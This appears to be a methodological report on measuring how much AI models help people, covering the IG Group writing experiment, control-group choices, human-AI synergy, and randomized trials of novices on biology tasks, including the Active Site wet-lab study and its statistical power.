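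| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Always mounting the sensor on the shaded side | Little directly, but it could suggest experiments |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how | The feel of a properly tightened seal | Very little in writing |

The paper's main example shows how asking questions can help and where it falls short. A group at Moscow State University had measured very low energy loss in vibrating sapphire crystals, with a quality factor (Q) of up to 4 × 10⁸. For about 20 years, nobody elsewhere got above roughly 5 × 10⁷. Physicists in Glasgow passed 10⁸ in June 1999, with a Moscow scientist working beside them. He had taught them to hang the crystal from a very short thread, to spend about half as long pumping out the air, and to keep varying the set-up for days before accepting a poor reading.

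A model could summarize all three lessons in a sentence. A published diagram even showed the short thread, but readers could easily assume the drawing wasn't to scale. Knowing which of many plausible changes to pursue would have been harder. Before the decisive visit, the Glasgow group had spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions with a crystal that turned out to be poor. They carried on because they had watched the Moscow scientist at work and trusted his results. A chatbot's list of possible causes might not have kept them going.

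The failed go-betweens in the laser study are also a reason to think a model's help could fail, because a model resembles someone who knows all the details but has never built the device. However, Collins reports only two such cases, and neither go-between could draw on anything like a modern model's training data.

Computer administration offers some evidence for the counter-argument. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) finds that system administrators with AI can complete advanced tasks without the usual repeated practice and troubleshooting. But they also do a lot of manual checking that their employers don't expect, and the paper warns of a long-term "learning debt". Mistakes also tend to show up sooner in software than in hardware, since a wrong command often produces an error within seconds, while a badly sealed connector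 may take two months to leak.

Researchers who work across disciplines also report that AI helps them more in fields they know less well. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), 80% of participants were highly confident in their main field and only 27% in their second field, where they found AI most useful. One participant, who was new to computational language research, used it to discover concepts she could then search for, which helped her ask better questions. But these are participants' own impressions, and people who know little about a field are the least able to notice bad advice. Laboratory trials with novices test AI's usefulness more directly.

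### The IG Group experiment

*The GenAI Wall Effect*, a working paper by Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment at IG Group, a British financial firm. The experiment measured how well people used AI outside their own field, and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) brought it to a wider audience in March 2026. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote articles for IG's website, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technical staff such as software developers and data scientists. Each planned an article and then wrote one. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use IG's own AI tool, and IG executives rated the work from 1 to 5.

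| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technical staff | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and the marketing specialists wrote almost as well as the analysts. The technical staff's articles scored about 13% lower than the analysts', but this gap between occupations doesn't measure uplift. Measuring uplift requires comparing technical staff with and without AI, and their writing scores were nearly identical. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, whereas Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI. Either way, AI hardly changed the quality of their writing, although it raised their planning score by a full point.

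AI did save time. Averaged over all participants, planning took 23 minutes with AI and about 63 without, and writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. So if the technical staff saved as much time as everyone else, they wrote articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time. A firm might be happy with that speed gain, but someone who looked only at the plans would have expected much better articles.

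The comparison with the analysts is less certain than the headlines suggest. If half of each group had AI, only six analysts did. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the writing gap would extend about half a point either side of 0.54. The equal scores for planning are just as uncertain and could hide a real difference. Because nobody can randomly assign people to be web analysts, part of the gap may also come from differences in motivation or effort.

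Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, attribute the gap to the technical staff's editing. The staff cut text below the best length for search engines and removed calls to action. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. But Harvard Business Review reports that many technical staff pasted in the tool's suggestions, which is a different problem from bad editing. Executives could have rated the tool's unedited drafts as an AI-alone condition. A score of 3.9 would have meant that the technical staff's editing made the drafts worse, while a score of 3.4 would have meant that the marketing specialists improved them.

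The most relevant result for the buoy team is that people can use AI to make a good plan in an unfamiliar field and still not carry it out well. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that applying unfamiliar technical information under time pressure resembles professional work, including engineering. That supports applying the result to other kinds of task to some extent, but writing differs from building in important ways. A model can produce a complete article that people may simply hand in, whereas someone still has to cut and seal a buoy's housing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang in which most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing.

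Engineers also get feedback that IG's writers did not. A technical specialist who deleted a useful paragraph saw no consequence, whereas a builder whose housing leaks in a bucket knows to try again. Frequent, easy tests might therefore let non-specialists recover from poor judgement, in which case the gap at IG would overstate their difficulty in engineering. The gap could understate that difficulty where the first real test is a six-month deployment. The experiment also dates from 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to move as AI improves. IG's result is stronger evidence for measuring planning and execution separately than for how large the gap between them would be for engineers today.

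### Four designs that separate summary from material help

Researchers could give one group of teams an excellent fixed literature review instead of a model. Suppose a trial finds the following averages:

- 12 weeks of readings for teams with their usual tools
- 15 weeks for teams that also receive the review
- 16 weeks for teams that also have the model

The uplift from the model is four weeks, but good access to the literature accounts for three of them. The model therefore adds one week beyond what the team could have gained by buying a literature review. Detecting a one-week effect takes about 16 times as many teams as detecting a four-week effect. The review's author must also finish before seeing the teams' designs, because a review tailored to those designs would be consulting.

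This design is a proposal, although a developer may have run something like it privately. Shen and Tamkin's programming trial came fairly close, because its control group had a fixed text on the right subject, the code library's documentation. But that group could also search the web, so the trial did not measure how much the text alone helped.

A second possibility is to give some teams a version of the same model that only summarises. It would condense papers and explain terms but not recommend a battery or diagnose a fault. Comparing these teams' results with those of teams using the full model would estimate the value of advice, with the interface and writing style held constant. The boundary between summary and advice is hard to enforce. A team can ask for a summary of "what these papers imply for our wiper", and the choice of what to include in a summary can steer a decision. Frustrated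 participants may also use another chatbot at home.

This is also a proposal for engineering projects, but researchers have run a related experiment in advertising. In *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), participants used a model either as a sounding board, which commented on their ideas, or as a ghostwriter, which drafted the advertisement. The researchers then measured clicks on major social media platforms. Non-experts with the sounding board closed the gap with experts, while experts with the ghostwriter did worse than experts without AI. The model's role clearly mattered, and the experiment shows that researchers can restrict a model in this way. But neither role was pure summary, so the value of summary alone is still unknown.

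Researchers can also keep logs that trace each piece of advice to a decision and then to a test result. The team writes down its plan before consulting the model, then records what the model recommended, what the team changed, and how the old and new versions performed. The log has to include harmful advice. Suppose 24 recommendations change the design. Ten save the project a week each, nine make no difference, and five delay it by two weeks each. A report that covered only the successes would list ten useful contributions, even though the advice saved no time overall.

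Such a log for human teams working with AI is a proposal, but parts of it have precedents. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between its hypotheses, ran them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. This links an idea to a test result, but without a human decision in between. Collins traced how knowledge passed between people by asking who had told them what, using visible differences between their lasers to guide his questions. He acknowledges a weakness of interviewing people afterward, quoting a physicist who said that people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. Teams should therefore write the log as they work, though even a complete log doesn't replace a control group.

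The last study design uses problems whose published solutions contain a known flaw or omission. Teams might receive a paper on a sensor housing that specifies the wrong sealant or leaves out a necessary curing time. A faithful summary would repeat the flaw. Researchers would record whether the team finds it before building, after a failed test, or never, and compare teams with and without the model. The set also needs sound solutions, to measure how often the model objects wrongly. If 10 of 50 solutions are flawed and a model objects to eight of those and to 20 of the sound ones, it has caught 80% of the flaws, but only 29% of its objections are right, and a team that acted on all of them would change 20 sound solutions needlessly.

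This trial with people is also only a proposal. Something similar happened by accident, without human participants, when articles on the Spanish plume misled an AI tool about moisture. Researchers could use real papers with errors that their authors have found but not yet corrected in print, so that a model can't have learned the correction in training. Planted errors are easier to obtain, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones, which can look reasonable, as the demand for precisely machined laser electrodes did until somebody tried using a banister rail.

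## Choosing the comparison and keeping it clean

All four designs need a group that works without the full model, and what that group has instead can change the result as much as the model does. Suppose buoy teams with a new model collect 16 weeks of readings on average. Here are four invented control groups to compare them with.

| What the control teams have | Their average | Uplift from the new model |
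|---|---|---|
| No internet, library or AI | 4 weeks | +12 |
| Usual tools, including web search | 12 weeks | +4 |
| Usual tools and last year's AI model | 16 weeks | 0 |
| Usual tools and a marine engineer on call | 19 weeks | −3 |

Comparison with a control group that has no tools measures how much the model helps people who have no other source of information. A crew repairing the buoy offshore with a model stored on a laptop might be in that position, but hardly anyone planning a project is. Web search alone would have accounted for eight of the 12 weeks.

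Comparing the model with web search shows what the model adds to the information anyone can already look up, which is what studies of misuse need to measure.

Giving the control group last year's model shows how much the new release adds, which matters to a developer deciding whether to release it and to a firm deciding whether to pay for the upgrade. If both models give teams a four-week gain over web search, the trial will show zero uplift even though the new model is useful. Small gains can also build up unnoticed. If five releases in a row each add a one-week gain, no trial against the previous model will show more than one week, although teams end up five weeks better off. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid it by also comparing each release with an older reference that stays fixed.

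Comparing the model with an engineer on call tests whether the model can replace a consultant. Finishing three weeks later with the model may be acceptable if the engineer costs far more. Some studies instead have experts do the task themselves. The experts' score helps readers judge how good 16 weeks is, but it isn't a counterfactual, because novices wouldn't become experts if they lost access to the model.

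### When web search includes AI

Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some of its search results, so a control group with "internet search" may be using a language model without having asked for one. Suppose these summaries raise the average for the web-search teams from 12 weeks to 14. Allowing them would then reduce the measured uplift from four weeks to two.

Both results can be right, because a trial that forbids the summaries measures how much language models help compared with having none, while one that allows them measures how much this model adds to the tools people already have. Trials from 2023 and 2026 may both have "internet only" control groups but make different comparisons, so a report should state which search features participants could use. Researchers can also run both control groups, but three groups need 50% more participants than two for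 the same precision in each comparison.

Tools that people don't usually think of as AI cause the same difficulty. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that programmers had automatic code completion before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a trial of Copilot measures its effect relative to those earlier tools.

A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical trial with both kinds of comparison. In the trial, 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases of the sort that general practitioners refer to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI products. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't.

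The condition without AI shows what the technology adds. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 66% of American physicians already use language models, so the free-choice condition is closer to the way many physicians now work. A hospital deciding whether to buy GPT-5.4 for physicians who already have other AI tools should compare GPT-5.4 with the free-choice condition.

### Humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI

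A control group without AI can show that a model helps people, but it can't show whether the people contribute anything once they have the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: humans alone with their ordinary tools, AI alone, and humans with AI. If H, A and HA are the average scores in these conditions, then

uplift = HA − H

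synergy = HA − max(H, A)

where max(H, A) is the higher of the two scores. Synergy is positive only if people with AI do better than both people without it and the AI without people.

For example, researchers might ask for diagnoses of 100 faulty oxygen sensors. People with web search get 30 right, the model alone gets 70 right, and people with the model get 55 right. The uplift is 55 − 30 = 25, and the synergy is 55 − 70 = −15. This could happen if people replace 20 of the model's 70 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and correct only five of its 30 mistakes.

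This model is worth using for people who would otherwise have only web search. But the people who used it would have got 15 more right if they had copied its answers without thinking, so the large uplift doesn't show that the model and its users work well together.

Synergy is less informative when the model can't do the whole job. A language model can't cut or seal a housing, so the AI-alone score for a finished buoy is zero weeks, and synergy equals uplift (16 − 12 = 4). The AI-alone condition is therefore most useful for the parts of a project that people do on a computer. It is also inexpensive to run, and developers often run it without a human group.

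Vaccaro and colleagues define both quantities as ratios, HA/H and HA/max(H, A), instead of differences. A ratio is easy to explain, but it becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds, whether 1% or 90% of the people with AI do. They treat an infinite ratio as a warning that people have gained an ability they lacked. In a small trial the warning may be false, because even if none of 20 control participants succeeds, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as about 14%.

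#### What studies of all three conditions have found

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results included a score for AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

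*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three researchers, found this pattern in mostly older, non-generative systems, with an uplift of 0.64 and a synergy of −0.23. Finding the same signs in an almost entirely new set of studies makes a fluke less likely, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that synergy has worsened.

Part of the negative synergy could be a statistical artefact. If people alone and AI alone are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any study, and researchers compare the combination with that higher score. This lowers the synergy estimate by about 0.56 times the standard error of each score. With 50 independent results in each condition, the reduction is about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too small to explain −0.35.

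Results also varied a lot around the averages, and more than 90% of that variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Uplift was larger where the AI alone did better than the people alone, and both uplift and synergy were higher where people and AI handled different parts of the task. Those associations may have other causes, since nobody randomly assigned experiments to divide the task. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents could also have affected the estimates.

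Medical trials show that a capable model can produce little uplift. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage in diagnosing cases over physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases. A trial published in 2026 did find an improvement, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

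In Wu and colleagues' trial, physicians with AI scored below many AI systems working alone. When physicians used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Positive synergy was possible. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

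The grading may exaggerate the gap. An AI grader compared each plan with a long list of appropriate actions and often counted an action as missing if the physician implied it without writing it down. Busy physicians probably leave more unsaid than language models do.

AI alone is not always better than people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of pretrial risk scores in which algorithmic recommendations did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or with a language model would have made them less accurate. The researchers randomised only whether the judge saw the recommendation, then used the same cases to estimate how accurate AI alone would have been. Their method could make it possible to compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI in places where nobody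 would let an algorithm decide by itself.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared four groups: novices with AI models, novices with only the internet, trained experts, and models alone. The work came mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The tasks, all done on a computer, included multiple-choice questions, short-answer questions, programming tasks and a long virology task. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

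Ten people without science backgrounds did the written tests over two months, switching conditions from one task to the next. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks and the long virology task, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition. The AI condition offered several models from spring 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Control participants could search the internet but had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI Overviews.

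Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.5-fold, or 12 to 13 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, rose from about 0.05 to 0.22. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

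The next table compares percentage scores on several of the tests. The last column shows the score of novices with models minus the comparison score.

| Type of test | Comparison | Comparison score | Novices with models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with pathogens | Novices, internet only | 10.4 | 41.3 | +30.9 |
| Laboratory work with pathogens | Experts | 31.0 | 41.3 | +10.3 |
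| Laboratory work with pathogens | Average model alone | 41.1 | 41.3 | +0.2 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Novices, internet only | 5.1 | 27.7 | +22.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Experts | 22.2 | 27.7 | +5.5 |
| Molecular biology techniques | Experts | 32.5 | 25.3 | −7.2 |
| Molecular biology techniques | Models alone | 49.2 | 25.3 | −23.9 |
| Very hard academic questions | Best model alone | 21.1 | 27.8 | +6.7 |
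| Long virology task | Novices, internet only | 58.2 | 53.4 | −4.8 |

On the pathogen test, the uplift is about 31 points and the synergy is at most 0.2. The synergy could be negative, because the best model may have scored well above the average one. Novices could use several models but had no answer key for checking which to trust, so neither the average nor the best model is obviously the right comparison.

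The AI-alone scores for the written tests probably understate what the models could do. The models answered from a single prompt, while the novices could spend hours questioning them, compare their answers and request research reports. The apparent synergy on the very hard academic questions is doubtful for the same reason. That test also had only 18 questions, and some participants found the questions posted in full online.

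Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the same kinds of test. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but some of their advantage may have come from the extra time. A fairer comparison would give experts up to 90 minutes too. Adding a fourth group, experts with models, would show whether the models narrow the gap between novices and experts or raise the scores of both.

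On the long virology task, the models gave no measurable uplift. Both human groups had received a published paper central to the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models with little to add. If so, the comparison resembles the proposed trial in which the control teams get a literature review. But only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. They could test their explanation by giving the paper to only half of each group.

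The written results are also hard to generalize because the roughly 400 answers came from only ten people. The trial therefore covered many questions but few kinds of user. Some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical novice lacks. On the other hand, the models were already old when the paper was published, so people using current models might gain more.

Novices with models became more confident as well as more accurate. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control group. Even with models, the answers they were certain of were wrong more often than right.

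### Consultants on data-science tasks

In "Generative AI and the temporary upskilling of knowledge workers" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues chose tasks that their AI model could not solve by itself. Head Topics' *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は 使わない人材との能力差、BCG約500人で検証 Nature系列誌*, a Japanese news summary, reports that 573 BCG consultants took part and that the main analysis covers 487 of them. None specialised in data science or had to write code for their job.

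The researchers randomly divided the consultants into two groups. One received ChatGPT running GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it. The other received training in using Google and technical question-and-answer sites. Each consultant did two of three tasks, chosen at random: cleaning data with Python code, finding errors in a statistical analysis, and working out how well match data can predict football results. GPT-4 did not complete the tasks correctly on its own, so the consultants had to make decisions along the way.

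The consultants with ChatGPT did better on all three tasks, with the largest gain in coding. There they reached 86% of a benchmark set by data scientists, according to BizTechReports' *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers*, a repost of BCG's press release. That was 49 percentage points more than consultants without AI, which implies that the control group reached about 37%. The consultants with ChatGPT also finished about 10% faster than the data scientists.

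This is good evidence that a model can help people do things that neither they nor the model could do alone. Participants could not have earned a fully correct result by pasting in GPT-4's first answer. The size of the synergy depends on the partial score GPT-4 would have earned alone. The synergy equals the full uplift of 49 points if GPT-4 would have scored zero on coding, but it could be much smaller if GPT-4 would have completed most of the steps before making a mistake.

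OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and BCG (2024) described the experiment two years before the journal did. Current models could probably solve at least some of the tasks unaided. With such a model, the uplift might be larger, but the consultant would have less to contribute and the synergy could turn negative. The result is not evidence of a lasting division of labour between people and AI.

The gains also depended on having the tool. Head Topics reports no sign that the consultants retained the skills afterward. They also became more confident than the control group that GPT-4 could solve problems that were beyond it. BCG found in an earlier experiment that its consultants who relied on GPT-4 for a task beyond its ability did worse than those without it. Both BCG and OpenAI, which employed some of the researchers, have a commercial interest in the tool's success.

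### Threats to the comparison and what the remedies cost

A well-chosen control group can still fail in practice. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues asked 16 experienced researchers what had gone wrong in their studies and how to prevent it. They had approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 who agreed worked at an AI company. The interviews show which problems these researchers worry about, but not how often each problem occurs or how much it changes a result. RAND's edition of the paper, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, is part of a working-paper series and may not have been formally peer reviewed.

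#### Contamination

Contamination is the use of AI by people assigned to work without it. It is easier in these trials than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If using the model helps every team equally, then

observed uplift = (share using it in the AI group − share using it in the control group) × gain from using it

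Suppose the gain is four weeks, every team in the AI group uses the model, and a quarter of the control teams secretly use it too. The observed uplift is 0.75 × 4 = 3 weeks.

Removing the teams that cheated can make the error worse. Suppose those teams were struggling and would have collected only six weeks without help. The remaining control teams average 14 weeks instead of 12, so the estimated uplift falls to two weeks. It is better to keep every team in its randomly assigned group and divide the observed three weeks by 0.75, which gives the correct answer of four. This works if the assignment affects results only through use of the model. It also widens the confidence interval by a third and requires an accurate count of which teams used the model.

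Practitioners suggest getting that count through an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Researchers can also supply locked-down laptops, block websites or supervise participants. These measures work for an afternoon, but they are hard to enforce for six months and make the work less realistic. Rewards for good results encourage effort in both groups, but they also encourage cheating in the control group. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tests were staff paid by the hour without bonuses, so they had little reason to cheat, but also less reason to try hard than someone with a real project.

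Participants can also pass on what they learned from the AI without sharing the tool. If one buoy team tells another that the model recommended a wiper, both teams benefit. Researchers can prevent this by assigning whole offices to the same condition, but this makes the results less precise. By the formula given earlier for papers that repeat each other, 20 people in an office whose results correlate at 0.1 provide about as much information as seven independent people.

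#### A model that changes during the study

A developer can alter a model's safety filters or instructions without changing its name. One interviewee noticed, while the team was designing an experiment, that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Participants who use a model before such a change receive a different treatment from those who use it after. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' study, and the researchers added it to the available models. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

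Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version available, unchanged, until the trial ends. This depends on the developer's cooperation, and the frozen version may be obsolete by the time a long trial is published. Real teams also receive updates, so a trial of a frozen model measures something narrower than the effect of six months' access to a product.

If the model changes anyway, researchers can estimate the uplift before and after the change. They should run both groups throughout the study, so that the change doesn't coincide with a change in who is taking part. This analysis needs a large sample, because with half of the participants on each side of the change, the confidence interval for the difference between the two uplifts is twice as wide as the interval for the overall uplift.

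#### Different levels of skill with AI

People who have never used a chatbot may gain little from one at first and much more after six months of practice. In a small trial, most of the skilled users can end up in one group by chance. Researchers can avoid this by measuring skill beforehand and randomising beginners and experienced users separately. The main extra requirement is a reliable test of skill.

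Researchers can also train every participant, as in the BCG trial, where both groups received training suited to their tools. But trained participants no longer represent people who receive a licence and no instructions, so a firm that will not pay for the training should not expect the same gain. A developer worried about misuse has the opposite concern, because an attacker may practise for months and become more skilled than the participants. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people can use a model today from how well they will use it in a few years. A trial with beginners measures only the first, so a safety study might add a group of highly practised users, though they are scarcer and more expensive to recruit.

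#### Expectations

Participants know whether they have the AI, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Those who have it may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those who don't may be disappointed and give up sooner. The measured uplift then combines the model's help with the effect of participants knowing whether they have it. This may not matter to a firm, whose staff will also know they have the AI, but it matters more to someone who wants to isolate the model's contribution.

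Hiding from markers which group each participant was in is easier, but it only prevents bias in the marking. Markers may also guess the group from the writing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. Multiple-choice answers and physical measurements, such as the number of weeks of usable readings, avoid this problem.

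Giving the control group something of its own, as the BCG researchers did with search training, may reduce disappointment. But it changes the counterfactual, because ordinary consultants don't receive a course in searching the web. Researchers could also give the control group an older model without telling participants which version they have. That would make expectations more equal, but the study would then measure the improvement between models, not the total effect of AI.

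#### Unrepresentative participants

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they study students or professionals with different motives. Cost can also limit who takes part, and one interviewee used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. BCG's consultants were probably better educated and more used to unfamiliar problems than most office workers, so results from them may not apply to other firms. Tasks can be unrepresentative too, for example when software developers choose which of their own tasks enter a trial.

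Paying for the right participants usually means having fewer of them. If practising lawyers cost four times as much as students, the same budget pays for a quarter as many participants, which makes the confidence interval twice as wide. Researchers can instead give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in their sample, but this works only if the sample contains some of them, so reweighting ten novices can't make them represent determined attackers.

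Firms that introduce a tool in stages have a cheaper option. The offices still waiting for the tool can serve as the control group, provided the order in which offices receive it is unrelated to their ability or enthusiasm. The participants are then the people the firm cares about. However, managers often give new tools to enthusiastic offices first, which brings back the selection effect. They can avoid this by drawing lots for the order, although some enthusiastic offices will then have to wait.

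## Measuring success on the whole project and on its steps

Researchers have to decide what counts as success. They can record one end-to-end outcome, such as whether the buoy returns 26 weeks of readings, or many step-level outcomes, such as whether its housing passes a pressure test. Teams ultimately care about end-to-end success, but few achieve it on a hard project, so researchers have few successes to compare. Step-level outcomes give more information, but doing better on the steps may not lead to more finished projects.

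Suppose 100 buoy teams work without an AI model and 100 work with one. This table shows how many teams reach each stage, using invented numbers.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished design | 60 | 90 |
| Built buoy | 40 | 60 |
| Passed harbour test | 20 | 24 |
| 26 weeks of readings | 8 | 8 |

A study that ended after the design step would report a gain of 30 percentage points. A study that recorded only the last row would report no effect, and would not show that the model had helped with the design or that teams lost this advantage while building and testing.

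### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

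Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them, and allowed unlimited attempts. The primary outcome, meaning the main result the researchers chose in advance to test, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

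The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results, and kept the two groups in separate rooms. They switched off the safety classifiers that screen requests to the models. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. Staff mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors did not know which group had made them. In a final survey, four control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

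Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each ratio.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
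| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and significant. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. With four independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one will look significant even if the models have no effect. People who attend nearly every session may also differ from those who drop out.

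The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, with an interval from one to 11 days.

### Why the null result is weak evidence of no effect

The interval for the primary outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. One more success in the model group would have made the two groups nearly equal. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also warns that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

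A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a rise from a success rate of p₁ to p₂ with that power, at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, they need roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

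The trial had about 76 participants per group. If the models had really doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had about a 28% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power).

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and needs fewer people than a two-sided test, about 250 per group. They estimated that their study had roughly 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, and only 73% power to detect even a tripling.

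They had assumed much higher success rates when planning the study, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. People without models grew cells about as often as assumed (55%, against an assumed 53%), but only 18% assembled the DNA (59% assumed) and only 12% produced the virus (42% assumed).

This is a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that hardly anyone in either group succeeds, making it difficult to tell the groups apart. With an easier task or more time, the study would have been much more informative with the same number of people. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60% takes only about 39 people per group.

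The result is still some evidence against a large effect. The observed counts are about 2.6 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they doubled the success rate, using the baseline success rate that best fits the data in each case. Someone who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 72%, which is far from proof that the models don't help.

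### What forecasters had expected

The trial is much stronger evidence against what people had predicted. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 people before the results came in: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists, and 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for completing all three core tasks was 12% without models and 27% with them.

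The 95% interval for the model group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so 27% was far too high. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which also excludes the 15-point gain implied by the medians. But the superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%, and the trial can't rule out a doubling of the success rate. People overestimated how well novices would do, but we can't tell from this trial how much they overestimated the models' relative effect.

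The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard these procedures are for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

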